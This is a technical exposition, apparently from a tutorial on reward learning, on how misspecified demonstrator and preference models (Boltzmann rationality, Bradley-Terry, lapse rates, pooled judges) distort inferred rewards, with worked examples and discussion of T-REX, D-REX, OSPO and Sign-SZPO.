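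For a single choice with no later steps, the model is identical to Boltzmann rationality with β equal to 1/α. The two models can differ greatly when actions lead to further choices. Suppose γ is 0.9 and α is 1. One action gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. The other gives no reward and leads to a room with ten doors, which all end the task without reward. Choosing uniformly among the ten doors has an entropy of ln(10), or 2.30, which is worth 2.07 after discounting. The demonstrator therefore enters the room 75% of the time, although she earns no reward by doing so.

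A Boltzmann learner with β = 1 that observes this behaviour infers that the room is better by 1.07, so it fails the optimum test. The opposite mismatch can be just as bad. If a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator prefers the room because it is better by 1, a learner that assumes maximum causal entropy attributes her preference to the ten doors. It subtracts the 2.07 and infers that the room is worse by 1.07.

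A wrong constant α, like a wrong constant β, is harmless because it only rescales the inferred reward. No other error preserves the order of policies. The demonstrators that leave the optimal policies intact are harder to describe, and Skalse and Abate don't attempt a simple summary.

### Wrong discount factors and wrong dynamics

To infer a reward from behaviour over several steps, the learner also needs a discount factor and a model of where each action leads. Skalse and Abate prove that if either is wrong, none of the three noise models guarantees that the inferred reward has even the right optimal policies. They call this quite surprising, because researchers usually choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily and often can't tell afterwards which one the demonstrator used.

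The cause is potential-based shaping, which is harmless only at the discount factor used to define it. Suppose an agent can travel from a start to a goal either directly or through a stopover, and we compare two reward functions for the three possible steps.

| | Start to stopover | Stopover to goal | Start to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward B | 90 | −99 | 1 |

At a discount factor of 0.9, going through the stopover is worth 0.9 under both rewards, since reward B gives 90 − 0.9 × 99 = 0.9. The direct trip is worth 1, so both rewards favour it, and a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator would behave identically under either. At 0.89, the stopover route is worth 0.89 under reward A and 1.89 under reward B, so only reward B favours it. A learner that infers a reward at 0.9 may settle on either, and optimising the inferred reward at 0.89 may then give the wrong route.

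Much of this damage is avoidable. The theorem compares the true and inferred rewards at a single discount factor. If the learner instead optimises its reward at the factor it used for inference, its policy takes the demonstrator's most frequent action in every state. For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, that action is optimal under her own discount factor, even if it differs from the learner's. The learner may still rank the other policies incorrectly, because the discount factor also determines how much an early mistake matters relative to a late one.

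Wrong dynamics are harder to work around. The learner would have to plan inside its own wrong model of the environment, whereas a policy trained by trial and error encounters the real one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates the problem with an agent on a grid whose opposite edges are joined. The agent moves where it intends on a dry floor, but on a slippery floor the action "right" takes it straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right with equal probability. The other actions slip in the same way.

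One reward might give 1 for any move to the right, diagonal or straight, and −1 for any move to the left. Another might give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for moving diagonally right, with the signs reversed for the left. On the slippery floor, "right" earns an average of 1 under both rewards, "left" earns −1, and "up" and "down" earn 0, so a demonstrator would behave identically under either. On the dry floor, diagonal moves never happen, so the second reward favours going left. A learner that is wrong about the floor can therefore infer a reward that favours the opposite direction from the true one.

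### How large the errors can be

In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate supposed that a nearly correct discount factor or model of the environment would lead to a nearly correct order of policies. Their 2024 paper shows that this is false in the worst case. It uses their measure of the distance between two rewards, which is half the straight-line distance between them after removing differences that don't affect the order of policies and scaling both to length 1. The measure is 0 if the rewards order all policies identically and 1 if they order them oppositely.

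This distance equals the sine of half the angle between the scaled rewards, so the 34-degree angle in the courier example corresponds to a distance of 0.29. The 2024 paper describes rewards at a distance of 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, but by its formula that distance corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and orthogonal rewards are 0.71 apart.

The exact condition for Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy extends the earlier lemma. Either model guarantees an error of at most ε if and only if the demonstrator behaves as the model predicts for some reward within ε of the true one. Skalse and Abate admit that this condition is hard to interpret, so they examine particular kinds of error separately.

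They prove that any mistake in the discount factor or the dynamics, however small, rules out a guarantee below 0.5. In the stopover example, a mistake of 0.01 in the discount factor changed the best route because reward B contained a bonus of 90 and a penalty of 99 that nearly cancelled. For a mistake of 0.0001 to do the same, the bonus and penalty would need to be a hundred times larger, which the theorem allows because it places no limit on the reward. A learner that prefers small rewards would choose A over B and avoid the problem, provided the true reward is also small.

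Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards can help. For instance, if only one kind of step earns a reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal. But the restriction must be true of the demonstrator, or it will exclude the correct reward.

Skalse and Abate also prove that if a noise model's policy varies continuously with the reward, even a slight change to the observed policy rules out any guarantee of an error below 1. Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy both meet this condition. Since 1 is the greatest possible distance between rewards, a tiny change in behaviour can completely reverse the inferred reward.

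The proof relies on demonstrators who are almost indifferent. With a β of 1, someone who values an action 0.02 above the alternative takes it 50.5% of the time, and someone who values it 0.02 below takes it 49.5% of the time. Their rewards are opposite, but their policies differ by only one percentage point. Requiring the reward to have some minimum size doesn't exclude such demonstrators, because shaping can make a reward larger without affecting behaviour.

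This result is much less worrying for a demonstrator with clear preferences. If the rate at which she chooses the better option falls from 70% to 69%, the inferred reward difference falls only from 0.85 to 0.80. Very reliable demonstrators raise a different problem. If a driver takes the ring road twice in 10,000 trips, the town centre once and the motorway otherwise, one trip more or less can change whether the learner ranks the ring road above the town centre, although the motorway still ranks first.

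Limiting how weak and how strong the preferences can be restores a guarantee for the Boltzmann model. The limits apply after removing the effects of shaping and of moving reward between outcomes. With these limits, each policy corresponds to one reward, and rewards that are far apart can't produce arbitrarily similar policies. The size of the change the learner can tolerate depends on the limits.

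### Careful about speed and careless about safety

A learner can draw the wrong conclusion about a new choice even if the demonstrator's most frequent action was the best one in every demonstrated choice. Suppose a demonstrator values an extra unit of speed at 1 and an extra unit of safety at 2. She chooses carefully when speed is at stake (β = 5) and carelessly when safety is (β = 0.5). The learner, which assumes β = 1 throughout, observes her in two situations. In the first, the options differ by one unit of speed and are equally safe. In the second, they differ by one unit of safety and are equally fast.

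| | True value | True β | Share of better choices | Inferred value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1 | 5 | 99.3% | 5 |
| Safety | 2 | 0.5 | 73.1% | 1 |

She picks the better option most of the time in both situations, so the learner passes the optimum test on the behaviour it has observed. It correctly recommends the faster option when both are equally safe, and the safer option when both are equally fast.

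The learner now faces a choice that the demonstrator never demonstrated, between one more unit of speed and one more unit of safety. She values a unit of safety twice as much as a unit of speed, but the learner chooses speed because its inferred reward gives speed five times the weight of safety. If it gives up a unit of safety for a unit of speed, the inferred return rises by 4 and the true return falls by 1. The inferred return also rises while the true return falls for every trade that gains between 0.2 and 2 units of speed per unit of safety lost.

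A different constant β wouldn't help. At 0.5 the learner infers 10 for speed and 2 for safety, and at 5 it infers 1 and 0.2, so speed always appears five times as valuable as safety. The inferred ratio of speed to safety is the true ratio multiplied by the demonstrator's β for speed divided by her β for safety. The true ratio is 1 to 2, so the order reverses whenever her β for speed is more than twice her β for safety. The same distortion would occur if two people with different β values had supplied the two sets of choices.

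More data of the same kind doesn't help either. The choices about speed determine only the product of β and the value of speed, which is 5, and the choices about safety determine only the corresponding product for safety, which is 1. It helps if the learner also sees the demonstrator choose between speed and safety. Suppose the demonstrator makes this choice with a β of 1, and so picks safety 73.1% of the time. If the learner sees all three situations equally often, its best fit is about 1.7 for speed and 2.0 for safety. These values are still inaccurate, but they rank safety above speed.

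Skalse and Abate's result on the optimum test doesn't cover this reversal, because it guarantees the best action only in situations where the learner has seen the demonstrator act. Extending a reward to new situations relies on features they share with the old ones, so the relative sizes of those features' weights matter. Their result on the ordering test does identify the problem, since it allows no variation in β between states. Even among demonstrated choices, the learner prefers mistakes about safety to mistakes about speed, when it should prefer the reverse.

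Shared features can also cause a reversal within a single, thoroughly observed situation. Suppose a driver who wants to save time has four routes. The table shows how often she takes each one.

| Minutes saved | Share of trips |
|---|---|
| 20 | 34% |
| 19 | 17% |
| 18 | 16% |
| 0 | 33% |

She takes the fastest route most often, so a learner with a separate value for each route would recommend it. A learner whose only feature is time saved has to fit all four routes' shares with one weight. Like the driver who kept missing his exit, she saves less time on average than random choice would (12.9 minutes against 14.25), so the fitted weight is negative, at −0.18 per ten minutes saved if the learner assumes a β of 1. This learner therefore recommends the slowest route. Skalse and Abate extend their theorems to restricted sets of rewards, but the theorems still require that the model can reproduce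 the demonstrator's behaviour exactly, which a single weight can't do here.

### Unlimited data, complete coverage and the same environment

The theorems describe what a learner converges to with unlimited data. A demonstrator who picks the better of two actions 70% of the time has a 5% chance of picking it in fewer than half of ten observations. If she picks it only 51% of the time, that chance is still about 38% after 100 observations, and the learner would need about 6,800 to be 95% sure of getting the sign of the reward difference right.

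When data are limited, even a constant error in β can distort a Bayesian learner's confidence. Suppose the learner considers it equally likely that action A is better than action B by 1 or worse by 1, and then sees the demonstrator choose A three times and B once. The odds that A is better are about 7 to 1 if the learner assumes a β of 1, and about 22,000 to 1 if it assumes a β of 5. It favours A in both cases, but in the second it has little reason to collect more data or act cautiously.

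The theorems also assume that the learner knows the demonstrator's policy in every state. A skilled demonstrator rarely visits the states that follow a mistake. With a β of 5 and a difference in value of 2, she chooses the worse of two actions about once in 22,000 decisions. She reaches a state that requires two such mistakes in a row about once in 485 million attempts. In practice the learner has no data there, so the reward it infers depends on how its features generalize from other states. Reward extrapolation may lead the learner into such states.

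Finally, the guarantees still hold if the agent starts somewhere else, but otherwise they apply only to the environment where the demonstrator acted. Skalse and Abate show that none of the three models can guarantee the right optimal policies after a change in the dynamics or the discount factor, even if the learner has modelled the demonstrator perfectly. On the slippery grid, a learner with the correct dynamics and the demonstrator's exact β still can't determine whether she likes moving right or only likes moving diagonally to the right, because the two rewards lead to different behaviour only when the floor is dry.

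## Modelling errors in comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model

Like Boltzmann rationality, the Bradley-Terry model is wrong about most judges in some respect. A judge may press the wrong button, lose concentration or overlook small differences. Each of these errors changes the link function, which maps reward differences to preference probabilities, but the learner still assumes that it is logistic.

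One common departure is a lapse rate, the share of comparisons that a judge answers at random. Suppose a judge lapses on 10% of comparisons and follows the Bradley-Terry model on the rest. If d is the difference in reward and σ is the logistic function, the judge picks the better item with probability

P = 0.05 + 0.9 σ(d)

A learner that ignores lapses takes the log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), as the difference in reward.

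| True difference | Share of better choices | Inferred difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.8% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 84.3% | 1.68 |
| 5 | 94.4% | 2.82 |
| 10 | 95.0% | 2.94 |

The inferred differences have the right sign and grow with the true ones, but lapses compress large differences more than small ones. Whether this matters depends on which pairs the judges compare and how the learner combines their answers.

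Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that a Bradley-Terry fit converges to the Bradley-Terry model with the smallest average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the judges' actual preference probabilities and the model's. The average weights each pair by how often it occurs in the data. If the model is wrong, the choice of pairs can therefore change the inferred reward, even with unlimited data.

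### Comparing every pair equally often

Suppose judges compare every pair of items equally often and the learner gives each item its own score. Let p(i, j) be the share of comparisons between i and j that i wins, and let rᵢ be the fitted score of item i. A small increase in rᵢ changes the log-likelihood in proportion to the sum of p(i, j) − σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) over all other items j. At the best fit this sum is zero, so for every item

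Σ p(i, j) = Σ σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

The fitted model therefore reproduces each item's average win rate exactly, even if it is wrong about individual pairs. An item with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate, because it does better against every shared opponent and wins more than half of the direct comparisons. So the fit ranks items by average win rate.

Under any increasing link, if item A has a higher true reward than item B, A is more likely than B to beat any third item, and A beats B more often than not. Lapses, inattention to small differences and overconfidence about large ones can all distort the spacing of the Bradley-Terry scores without changing the order of the items.

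The spacing still matters when a policy has uncertain outcomes. Suppose outcome A is worth 1, outcome B is worth 0, and a disaster is worth −50. If judges with a 10% lapse rate compare all three pairs equally often, the fitted scores are 0.80, 0 and −2.62. A policy that leads to A 95% of the time and to the disaster 5% of the time has a true return of −1.55, which is worse than B, but an inferred return of 0.63. Gambling on A is truly better than B only if the chance of disaster is below 2%, but it has a higher inferred return than B up to a 23% chance. The learner therefore fails the ordering test, which covers all policies, even though it ranks the three outcomes correctly.

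### A chain of comparisons that reverses the order

The fitted scores can also put the items in the wrong order if judges compare only some of the pairs. Suppose four items have true rewards of A = 1, B = 0, E = −2 and D = −4, and the lapse rate is again 10%. The table compares a fit to all six pairs with a fit to only three: A–D, D–E and E–B. Only differences between scores matter, so B is set to 0 in both fits.

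| Item | True reward | Average win rate, all pairs | Score, all pairs | Score, three pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 85% | 0.77 | −0.53 |
| B | 0 | 69% | 0 | 0 |
| E | −2 | 36% | −1.44 | −1.68 |
| D | −4 | 9% | −2.84 | −3.36 |

With three pairs, the data include no direct comparison of A and B, so the learner has to add up the differences along the chain. The true sum is 5 − 2 − 2 = 1. Lapses shrink the large difference much more than the two smaller ones, so the learner gets 2.82 − 1.68 − 1.68 = −0.53 and ranks A below B. A policy that switches from A to B raises the inferred return by 0.53 but lowers the true return by 1.

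The model predicts that A would beat B 37% of the time, but the judges would prefer A 71% of the time. More comparisons of the same three pairs wouldn't correct this error, because the model has three free differences between scores and already fits the three observed frequencies perfectly. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the fit recovers the judges' probabilities exactly whenever a Bradley-Terry model can represent them, but this guarantee covers only pairs that occur in the data.

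Taken as a ranking, the three comparisons show that A beats D, B beats E and E beats D, but not whether A or B is better. The learner infers this from the sizes of the log-odds, which depend on the link. A second learner that assumes a 10% lapse rate fits the same frequencies equally well and correctly puts A above B by 1. Christiano, Leike and colleagues made this correction in their 2017 experiments by assuming that judges answer at random 10% of the time.

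The assumed lapse rate can also be too high. If judges never lapse but the learner assumes a 10% lapse rate, a true difference of 2 is inferred as 2.49 and a true difference of 2.5 as 3.52. The learner therefore stretches large differences instead of compressing them.

A small error in the link can reverse the order. In the chain, A falls below B once the lapse rate exceeds about 3.2%. The Thurstone-Mosteller model, an older alternative to Bradley-Terry, uses the cumulative normal distribution as its link. When suitably scaled, the two links never differ by more than one percentage point. But suppose judges follow the normal link, A is 5 above D, and the other two differences in the chain are −2.9 each. A is then truly 0.8 below B, but a learner with the logistic link infers differences of 6.40, −3.07 and −3.07, which put A 0.26 above B. This happens because a small change in probability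 near 0% or 100% is a large change in log-odds.

A small number of direct comparisons can correct this error. In the original example with a 10% lapse rate, the fit ranks A above B if judges compare those two items just over 7% as often as each of the other pairs. A researcher who can choose the comparisons should therefore include some between the items that an optimiser is likely to choose between, rather than rely on comparisons that link them through much worse items.

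### Rewards that are linear in features

A learner that has to score new items can't fit a separate score for each one, so suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features with true weights w. Let x be the first item's features minus the second's. A judge prefers the first item with probability F(w · x), where F is an unknown increasing link function. The learner fits weights v assuming that F is logistic.

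Li and Duan (1989), in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, prove that a wrong link can leave the direction of the weights intact, so that the fitted weights are a multiple of the true ones. Their theorem has three main conditions:

- The loss is a convex function of the predicted value, as the Bradley-Terry loss is.
- The expected loss has a proper minimum.
- For any weights b, the average of b · x among comparisons with the same w · x is a linear function of w · x.

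Ruud (1983) had earlier given sufficient conditions of this kind for models of discrete choice.

The reason is easiest to see when the two items in each comparison appear in random order. For any candidate weights v, we can replace each prediction v · x by its average over all comparisons with the same w · x. The judge's answer depends on x only through w · x, so with a convex loss this averaging can't make the fit worse. By the third condition, the averaged prediction is c (w · x) for some number c. The weights cw therefore fit at least as well as v, and if F is increasing, the best c is positive. The learner then ranks all policies correctly, including those with uncertain outcomes, provided the reward is linear in the features.

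The third condition holds if x has an elliptically symmetric distribution, such as a normal distribution, in which points of equal density form ellipses or ellipsoids. It can fail badly for other data. Suppose a courier's true reward is deliveries minus complaints, as before, and judges have a 10% lapse rate. Half of the comparisons are between runs that differ only by one delivery, and the other half are between runs that differ only by five complaints. The learner infers 0.89 for a delivery and −2.82/5, or −0.56, for a complaint. Adding three deliveries and four complaints then raises the inferred return by 0.40 but lowers the true return by 1.

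Here the better run has one more delivery when the reward difference is 1, and no more deliveries when the difference is 5. No straight line fits both this pattern and its mirror image for negative differences. If the differences in deliveries and complaints were jointly normal, the learner would infer equal and opposite weights from the same judges.

Trajectories chosen by a policy need not satisfy the condition. Runs from a few saved policies form clusters. Counts can't fall below zero, and a crash cuts off every feature of a run at once. A policy may also produce features with a curved relation, for example if driving faster causes few accidents up to some speed and many beyond it. *Nonlinear Confounding in High-Dimensional Regression* (Li, 1997) notes that curved relations between explanatory variables are not uncommon and studies the difficulties they cause. The problem in the earlier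 courier example was more basic, because the demonstrations did not determine the weights, whatever the link.

There is some evidence that mild departures from an elliptical feature distribution do little harm. In *Slicing Regression*, Duan and Li (1991) study a method that estimates the direction of the weights without assuming a link function. They bound its bias and show that, with plenty of data, the bias is small if the features are nearly elliptical. Their bound doesn't apply to Bradley-Terry fits, but the shape of the feature differences is worth checking with either method, and the check requires no labels.

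Neural networks can also put items in the wrong order even if the link is right. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, prove that for standard networks, a logistic loss close to the lowest achievable doesn't guarantee the right order. Suppose a network can't score two nearly identical items more than 0.01 apart. Scoring them equally gives a loss of 0.693 per comparison, and the best correct scores give 0.688, so training does little to separate them. In the worst case, all the comparisons involve such a pair. Misordering similar items is harmless when they are about equally good, but not when a small visible difference has large consequences. Mohri and Zhong propose requiring a minimum gap between the scores that grows with how different the two items are.

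### Noise that depends on the items compared

All the favourable results so far assume the same link for every pair. In practice, some pairs are harder to judge than others with the same difference in reward. Suppose A is the best of three items and C is the worst, but A uses an unfamiliar technique, so judges evaluate it less reliably. They prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 75%, and B to C 99%.

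The judges favour the better item in every pair, but A's average win rate is 67.5% and B's is 69.5%, because B is easy to compare with C. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equally frequent comparisons therefore ranks B first, although A is better.

The fitting method can also change the ranking. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) treats the average win rate (the Borda score) and a Bradley-Terry projection as separate ranking targets. Its projection averages log-odds instead of probabilities. If judges preferred A to C 90% of the time, A would have the higher win rate, at 75%, but B would still have the higher average log-odds. If a single increasing link function applies to all pairs, both targets give the true order.

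A learner can avoid this problem by using only the majority answer for each pair. In the example, the majorities put A above B and B above C. But majority answers don't indicate how much better one item is than another. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) discusses a model in which the link may vary from pair to pair, provided judges are never more likely to choose the worse item. Any reward that puts every pair in the right order then explains the data equally well. If rewards are linear in features, enough varied comparisons can still determine the direction of the weights. Kallus doubts that comparisons are enough for more flexible rewards, and the learner may settle on a reward that orders each pair correctly but has a different optimal policy. This can happen because the optimal policy in his setting balances reward against staying close to a reference policy, so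 the sizes of the reward differences matter.

### Judges who want different things

Data sets often pool the answers of many judges. If the judges share a reward and differ only in reliability, and each is equally likely to see every pair, the pooled answers follow an increasing link other than the logistic link of the Bradley-Terry model. Pooling causes a more serious modelling error when the judges have different rewards.

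Suppose 60% of judges value A at 3 more than B, and 40% value B at 10 more than A. A wins 57% of the pooled comparisons, so the learner ranks A first, even though B's average reward over all judges is 2.2 higher. The fit is close to a majority vote here because once a judge almost always chooses the same item, a stronger preference hardly changes the data.

Adding a third item can reverse the ranking of the first two. Suppose 60% of judges rank A above B above C, 40% rank B above C above A, and judges make no errors. If the data contain only A and B, A comes first. If the data also contain C and judges compare all pairs equally often, the average win rates are 60% for A, 70% for B and 20% for C. B then comes first, even though no judge has changed their preference between A and B.

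Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward, and normally uses the logistic link. Mohri and Zhong cite work by Gölz and colleagues showing that, with diverse judges, DPO effectively acts as a Borda count and can represent their preferences poorly. Pooled preferences can also form a cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A model that gives each item a single score cannot reproduce a cycle, whatever link it uses.

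Passing the ordering test has no clear meaning for a pooled reward until someone chooses how to combine the judges' rewards into a single true reward. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model combines them implicitly, and the result depends on which items are in the data.

### T-REX with corrupted rankings

Brown and colleagues tested how ranking errors affect T-REX. They sorted the worst Hopper demonstrations by true return, then repeatedly swapped random neighbours in the list, using more swaps to put more pairs in the wrong order. Over nine training runs at each noise level, performance was relatively robust up to about 15% wrong pairs, then declined gradually.

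The nine demonstrations formed 36 pairs, so 15% is about five wrong pairs. Each swap reverses one pair, and the first few swaps mostly affect demonstrations with neighbouring ranks, so the largest differences in the ranking remain. This noise resembles the errors under an increasing link, which are most common between similar items. The experiment is a weaker test of errors that are equally common in every pair, where 15% wrong answers would correspond to a lapse rate of 30%, and it doesn't test a judge who consistently overlooks one feature.

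Brown and colleagues also collected human rankings for the eight Atari games through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Workers watched pairs of demonstrations with a short description of the game's goal and chose the better one or answered "Not Sure". The researchers collected six labels per pair, used the most common one for training, and dropped pairs with a tie or a "Not Sure" majority.

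Even after this filtering, only 63% to 88% of the labels agreed with the true scores, depending on the game. T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator on five of the eight games, compared with seven when the rankings were correct. Human errors are a more realistic test than random swaps, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of how many errors there were from the effect of which comparisons they affected.

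In a third test, the demonstrations were ranked by when the PPO agent produced them during training, with later runs assumed to be better. On most stages of the robot tasks, the results were comparable to those with true rankings. These ranking errors, too, were probably concentrated among runs from nearby points in training, since the agent was improving overall.

### Learning without a known link

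When the link is unknown, it can be estimated along with the scores. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) describes a method that alternates between adjusting the scores with the link held fixed and fitting the link as any non-decreasing function of the score differences. The method improved predictions and rankings on synthetic data and on results from football, baseball and tennis. It also tends to produce exact ties when the data can't establish a strict order. For A and B in the chain example, a tie would be more accurate than a confident ranking in either direction.

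With the right comparisons, the data can determine both the link and the rewards up to scale. Suppose judges prefer A to B exactly as often as they prefer B to C. Under a single increasing link, the two reward differences must be equal, so the difference between A and C is twice as large. Comparing A and C directly then gives the link's value at twice the original difference. Enough such triangles, with reward differences of many sizes, determine the link's shape. The chain example contains no triangle, so its link remains unknown.

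Kallus uses this idea to train a policy directly. His target is the policy with the highest average reward among those within a set distance of a reference policy, such as a language model before preference training. If the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the target policy's probability for each response is proportional to the reference probability times exp(r/β), where r is the response's reward and β is a positive constant. The log of the ratio of the two probabilities therefore equals r/β plus a term that is the same for all responses to a prompt. Each candidate policy thus implies a reward difference, up to scale, for every pair of responses to the same prompt, and the learner can look for the policy whose implied differences best explain the judges' choices under any increasing link.

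The method still needs several assumptions:

- The set of candidate policies contains the optimal one.
- One link applies to all pairs, so the noise doesn't depend on the responses compared.
- The comparisons cover the responses that the reference policy can produce, which holds if both responses in each pair are drawn from that policy.
- No candidate with a different optimal policy explains the same preferences through another link. Sufficiently varied triangles of comparisons guarantee this.

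OSPO, one version of the method, can't distinguish a reward from its negative, because reversing both the reward and the link leaves the predictions unchanged. Kallus chooses the sign afterwards by requiring the inferred differences to correlate positively with the judges' choices. Without that step, the learner could minimise the reward. The step relies on judges preferring better responses, so it can't detect a judge who usually prefers worse ones.

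Kallus tested three versions against DPO on simulated preferences with known rewards, using 1,000 comparisons in each of 1,000 repetitions. The link ranged from logistic to nearly flat for small reward differences. With the flattest link, judges picked the better response only 51% of the time when the rewards differed by 0.5, but 94% of the time when they differed by 2. All methods did well with the logistic link. DPO got worse as the link became flatter, while OSPO performed best throughout.

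A second experiment trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on comparisons of responses to 5,000 prompts, with scores from a separate reward model treated as true. DPO again got worse as the link departed from logistic. The other methods were more robust, although OSPO was less stable than in the simulation. Kallus says the experiment is small and should be read qualitatively. It tests the effect of errors in the link, but not whether the reward model's scores reflect what people want.

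*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) estimates neither a reward nor a link function. Its algorithm makes a small random change to the policy's parameters, runs both versions, and asks a judge which runs are better. If the changed policy wins a majority of the votes, the algorithm moves the parameters in the direction of the change, and otherwise in the opposite direction. The algorithm uses only the sign of the difference between the two policies, so compressing or stretching that difference does no harm.

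The guarantee requires a link function that is smooth and strictly increasing, has a positive slope at zero, and treats the two items symmetrically. The policy's true return must also vary smoothly with its parameters. Under these conditions, the algorithm approaches a point where small changes to the policy no longer improve the true return. This point may be only a local optimum, and some error remains if the judge can't distinguish policies that are close together.

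The judge also has to compare enough runs at once. Suppose one policy earns 10 in 30% of its runs and 0 in the rest, while another always earns 2. The first has the higher average return, but a Bradley-Terry judge who compares single runs prefers it only 38% of the time. A majority vote over many such comparisons would choose the worse policy. Comparing the policies' average returns over large batches of runs solves this in theory, but Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may not be able to assess large batches accurately.

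Their experiments used simulated judges on two MuJoCo robots, with one pair of runs per update. One judge had a logistic link and the other a linear one, in which the probability of preference rises in a straight line until it reaches 1. The table shows the average true return of the final policies. ZPG, an earlier algorithm by the same authors, uses the assumed link to estimate both the size and the sign of each difference. All methods except Sign-SZPO assumed a logistic link.

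| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, then PPO | 8.7 | −37.0 | 194.7 | 195.0 |
| Online DPO | 536.8 | 305.1 | 1,249.8 | 1,213.3 |
| ZPG | 1,733.5 | 1,345.6 | 3,078.8 | 2,830.8 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,588.9 | 1,541.7 | 3,054.7 | 3,006.1 |

With the linear link, ZPG lost 388 points on HalfCheetah and 248 on Hopper, while Sign-SZPO lost about 50 on each. ZPG still beat the other methods that assumed a logistic link, because the wrong link changed the size of its steps but not their direction.

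The results for the reward model are more worrying because, even with the correct link, PPO raised the inferred return while the true return fell below that of the starting policy. Zhang and Ying attribute this to a reward model that the finite data did not adequately constrain. They say that the wrong link made performance worse, but the reward model's results barely changed on Hopper, and the drop on HalfCheetah was smaller than the reported uncertainty.

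Sign-SZPO needs new runs and judgements throughout training, so it can't be used on a fixed set of demonstrations. It also produces no reward that a researcher could inspect or reuse in another environment.

Pukdee and colleagues do not assume that a true reward produced the comparisons. They show that the Bradley-Terry model represents the preferences exactly if the winning and losing items come independently from two separate sources. An item's fitted score is then the log of the ratio of its probability under the winners' source to its probability under the losers' source. They point out that researchers can meet this condition by design, for instance by using one generator for good responses and another for bad ones.

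When comparisons are labelled by which generator produced each response instead of by a judge, even a perfect fit doesn't guarantee the right order. Suppose the good generator produces excellent responses 10% of the time, adequate ones 80% and poor ones 10%, while the bad generator produces them 5%, 20% and 75% of the time. The ratios of these rates are 2 for excellent responses, 4 for adequate ones and 0.13 for poor ones, and the fitted scores are their natural logarithms, 0.69, 1.39 and −2.01. The learner ranks adequate responses above excellent ones because an adequate response is stronger evidence that the good generator produced it. D-REX also labels runs by how they were produced, ranking them by how much noise was added to the policy.

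## Ranking demonstrations by the amount of noise added

T-REX needs someone to rank the demonstrations, which can be tedious, or impossible if the demonstrations are old recordings of similar quality. D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation) avoids this through noise injection, which replaces some of a policy's actions with random ones. It ranks the resulting runs by the amount of noise added, without anyone judging them, so the ranking depends entirely on the assumption that more noise makes behaviour worse.

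### How D-REX produces its own ranking

Brown and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Clone the demonstrator by training a neural network to predict the demonstrator's action from the state. This technique is called behavioural cloning.
2. Run the clone at several noise levels. At noise level ε, each action is random with probability ε and the clone's own choice otherwise.
3. For each pair of runs from different noise levels, label the less noisy run as better.
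4. Fit a reward to these labels with T-REX.
5. Train a new policy to maximise that reward with reinforcement learning.

The robot tasks used 20 noise levels with five runs each, and the Atari games used five levels with 20 runs each. Both setups give the learner 100 ranked runs from as little as one demonstration. The *D-REX Project Page* notes that the steps can be replaced, so a researcher could use another cloning method or kind of disturbance.

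The ranked runs determine how the fitted reward weights each feature. If a robot moves more slowly and falls more often as ε rises, the reward favours speed and penalises falls. A feature that is equally common at every noise level gets no weight. Anything the demonstrator does consistently gets a positive weight, even if it is a useless habit, because noise disrupts habits as well as skills.

A clone usually performs about as well as the average demonstration, so the best runs in the ranking are no better than that, and the learned reward has to extrapolate from there.

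### What the proof establishes

Brown and colleagues say they prove that, with high probability, the clone's return falls at each higher noise level. The proof in their appendix actually concerns the number of suboptimal actions, and it makes these assumptions:

- The number of actions is finite, and every run has the same length, T.
- Each state has exactly one optimal action.
- The states in a run are independent of one another.
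- The clone picks the optimal action with the same probability, q, in every state.

With n available actions, the expected share of suboptimal actions is

p(ε) = (1 − q)(1 − ε) + ε(n − 1)/n

The first term covers mistakes by the clone, and the second covers random actions that are not optimal. With four actions and q = 0.7, a run of 1,000 steps contains 300 mistakes on average without noise, 525 at 50% noise and 750 at 100%. In long runs the actual count stays close to this average, so ranking runs by noise level almost always ranks them correctly by number of mistakes if the levels are far enough apart.

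The count rises with noise only if q is greater than 1/n, that is, only if the clone chooses the optimal action more often than random choice does. With four actions and q at 0.2, the count falls from 800 without noise to 750 with full noise. The appendix omits this condition because it simplifies the formula to 1 − q(1 − ε) by assuming a large number of actions.

More mistakes don't always mean a lower return, either. Ten wrong moves while a robot stands idle may lower the return less than one wrong move during a jump. The appendix adds a bound from earlier work on imitation learning to allow for mistakes that lead to further mistakes. If J is read as a total cost, the noisy clone's J exceeds the expert's by at most T²(1 − q(1 − ε)). This limit rises with noise, but the actual cost could still fall. If the cost of each step is at most 1, the total can't exceed T anyway, so the bound is informative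 only when the policy averages less than one mistake per run.

### Degradation curves and results

The proof therefore leaves the main assumption to be tested by experiment. Brown and colleagues partly trained PPO agents on two robot tasks and seven Atari games, cloned them, and plotted the clones' true return at each noise level. With little noise, the clones performed about as well as the average demonstration. As noise increased, their average return fell almost steadily to the level of random play.

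These curves show averages, but the labels apply to single runs, and a run often performs better than one with slightly less noise. For the robots, Brown and colleagues therefore discarded pairs whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3, which leaves 105 of the 190 possible pairs of levels.

They also checked the learned rewards on runs by PPO agents that had trained for longer than the demonstrator. Predicted and true returns were fairly strongly correlated on most tasks. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the learned reward included a large penalty just before a collision with an enemy.

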